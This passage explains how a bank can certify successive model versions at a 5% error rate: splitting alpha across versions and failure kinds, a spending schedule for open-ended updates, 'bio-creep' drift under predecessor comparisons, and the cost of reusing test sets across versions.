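If the bank tests 20 versions that are all at the threshold, each with α = 5%, the chance of certifying at least one is 64%. Dividing α equally, as the bank did earlier for four kinds of failure, also works across versions:

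| Certificates sharing the 5% | Clean queries per version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 4 (four kinds of failure, one version) | 4,380 |
| 12 (one kind of failure, twelve versions) | 5,478 |
| 48 (four kinds, twelve versions) | 6,864 |

Issuing 48 certificates instead of one multiplies the queries per version by only 2.3. If the number of versions is unknown, the bank can give version i a share α/(i(i + 1)), the schedule that Voráček uses for repeated checks. The first version then needs 3,688 clean queries and the tenth 7,693.

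A bank that retires each certificate when a new model version arrives may reasonably accept a 5% chance of error per certificate, unless a developer keeps submitting variants until one passes.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can let performance decline gradually through a series of approved updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". If the first model fails 0.5 times in 1,000 and each update may add up to 0.1, the failure rate can reach 1.1 in 1,000 by the sixth update without breaking the rule. One policy in the paper instead compares every update with the first approved model. The bank's fixed threshold prevents the same drift.

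Reusing one test set for several versions requires a larger correction, because each version may depend on earlier results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) represents the possible versions as a tree that branches at every approval or refusal. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, there are up to 31 possible versions over five rounds. Dividing α equally among them requires 6,427 clean queries per version, compared with 4,603 if the bank draws new messages for each of the five rounds. Each version must still answer every message, so reusing the set saves no model calls.
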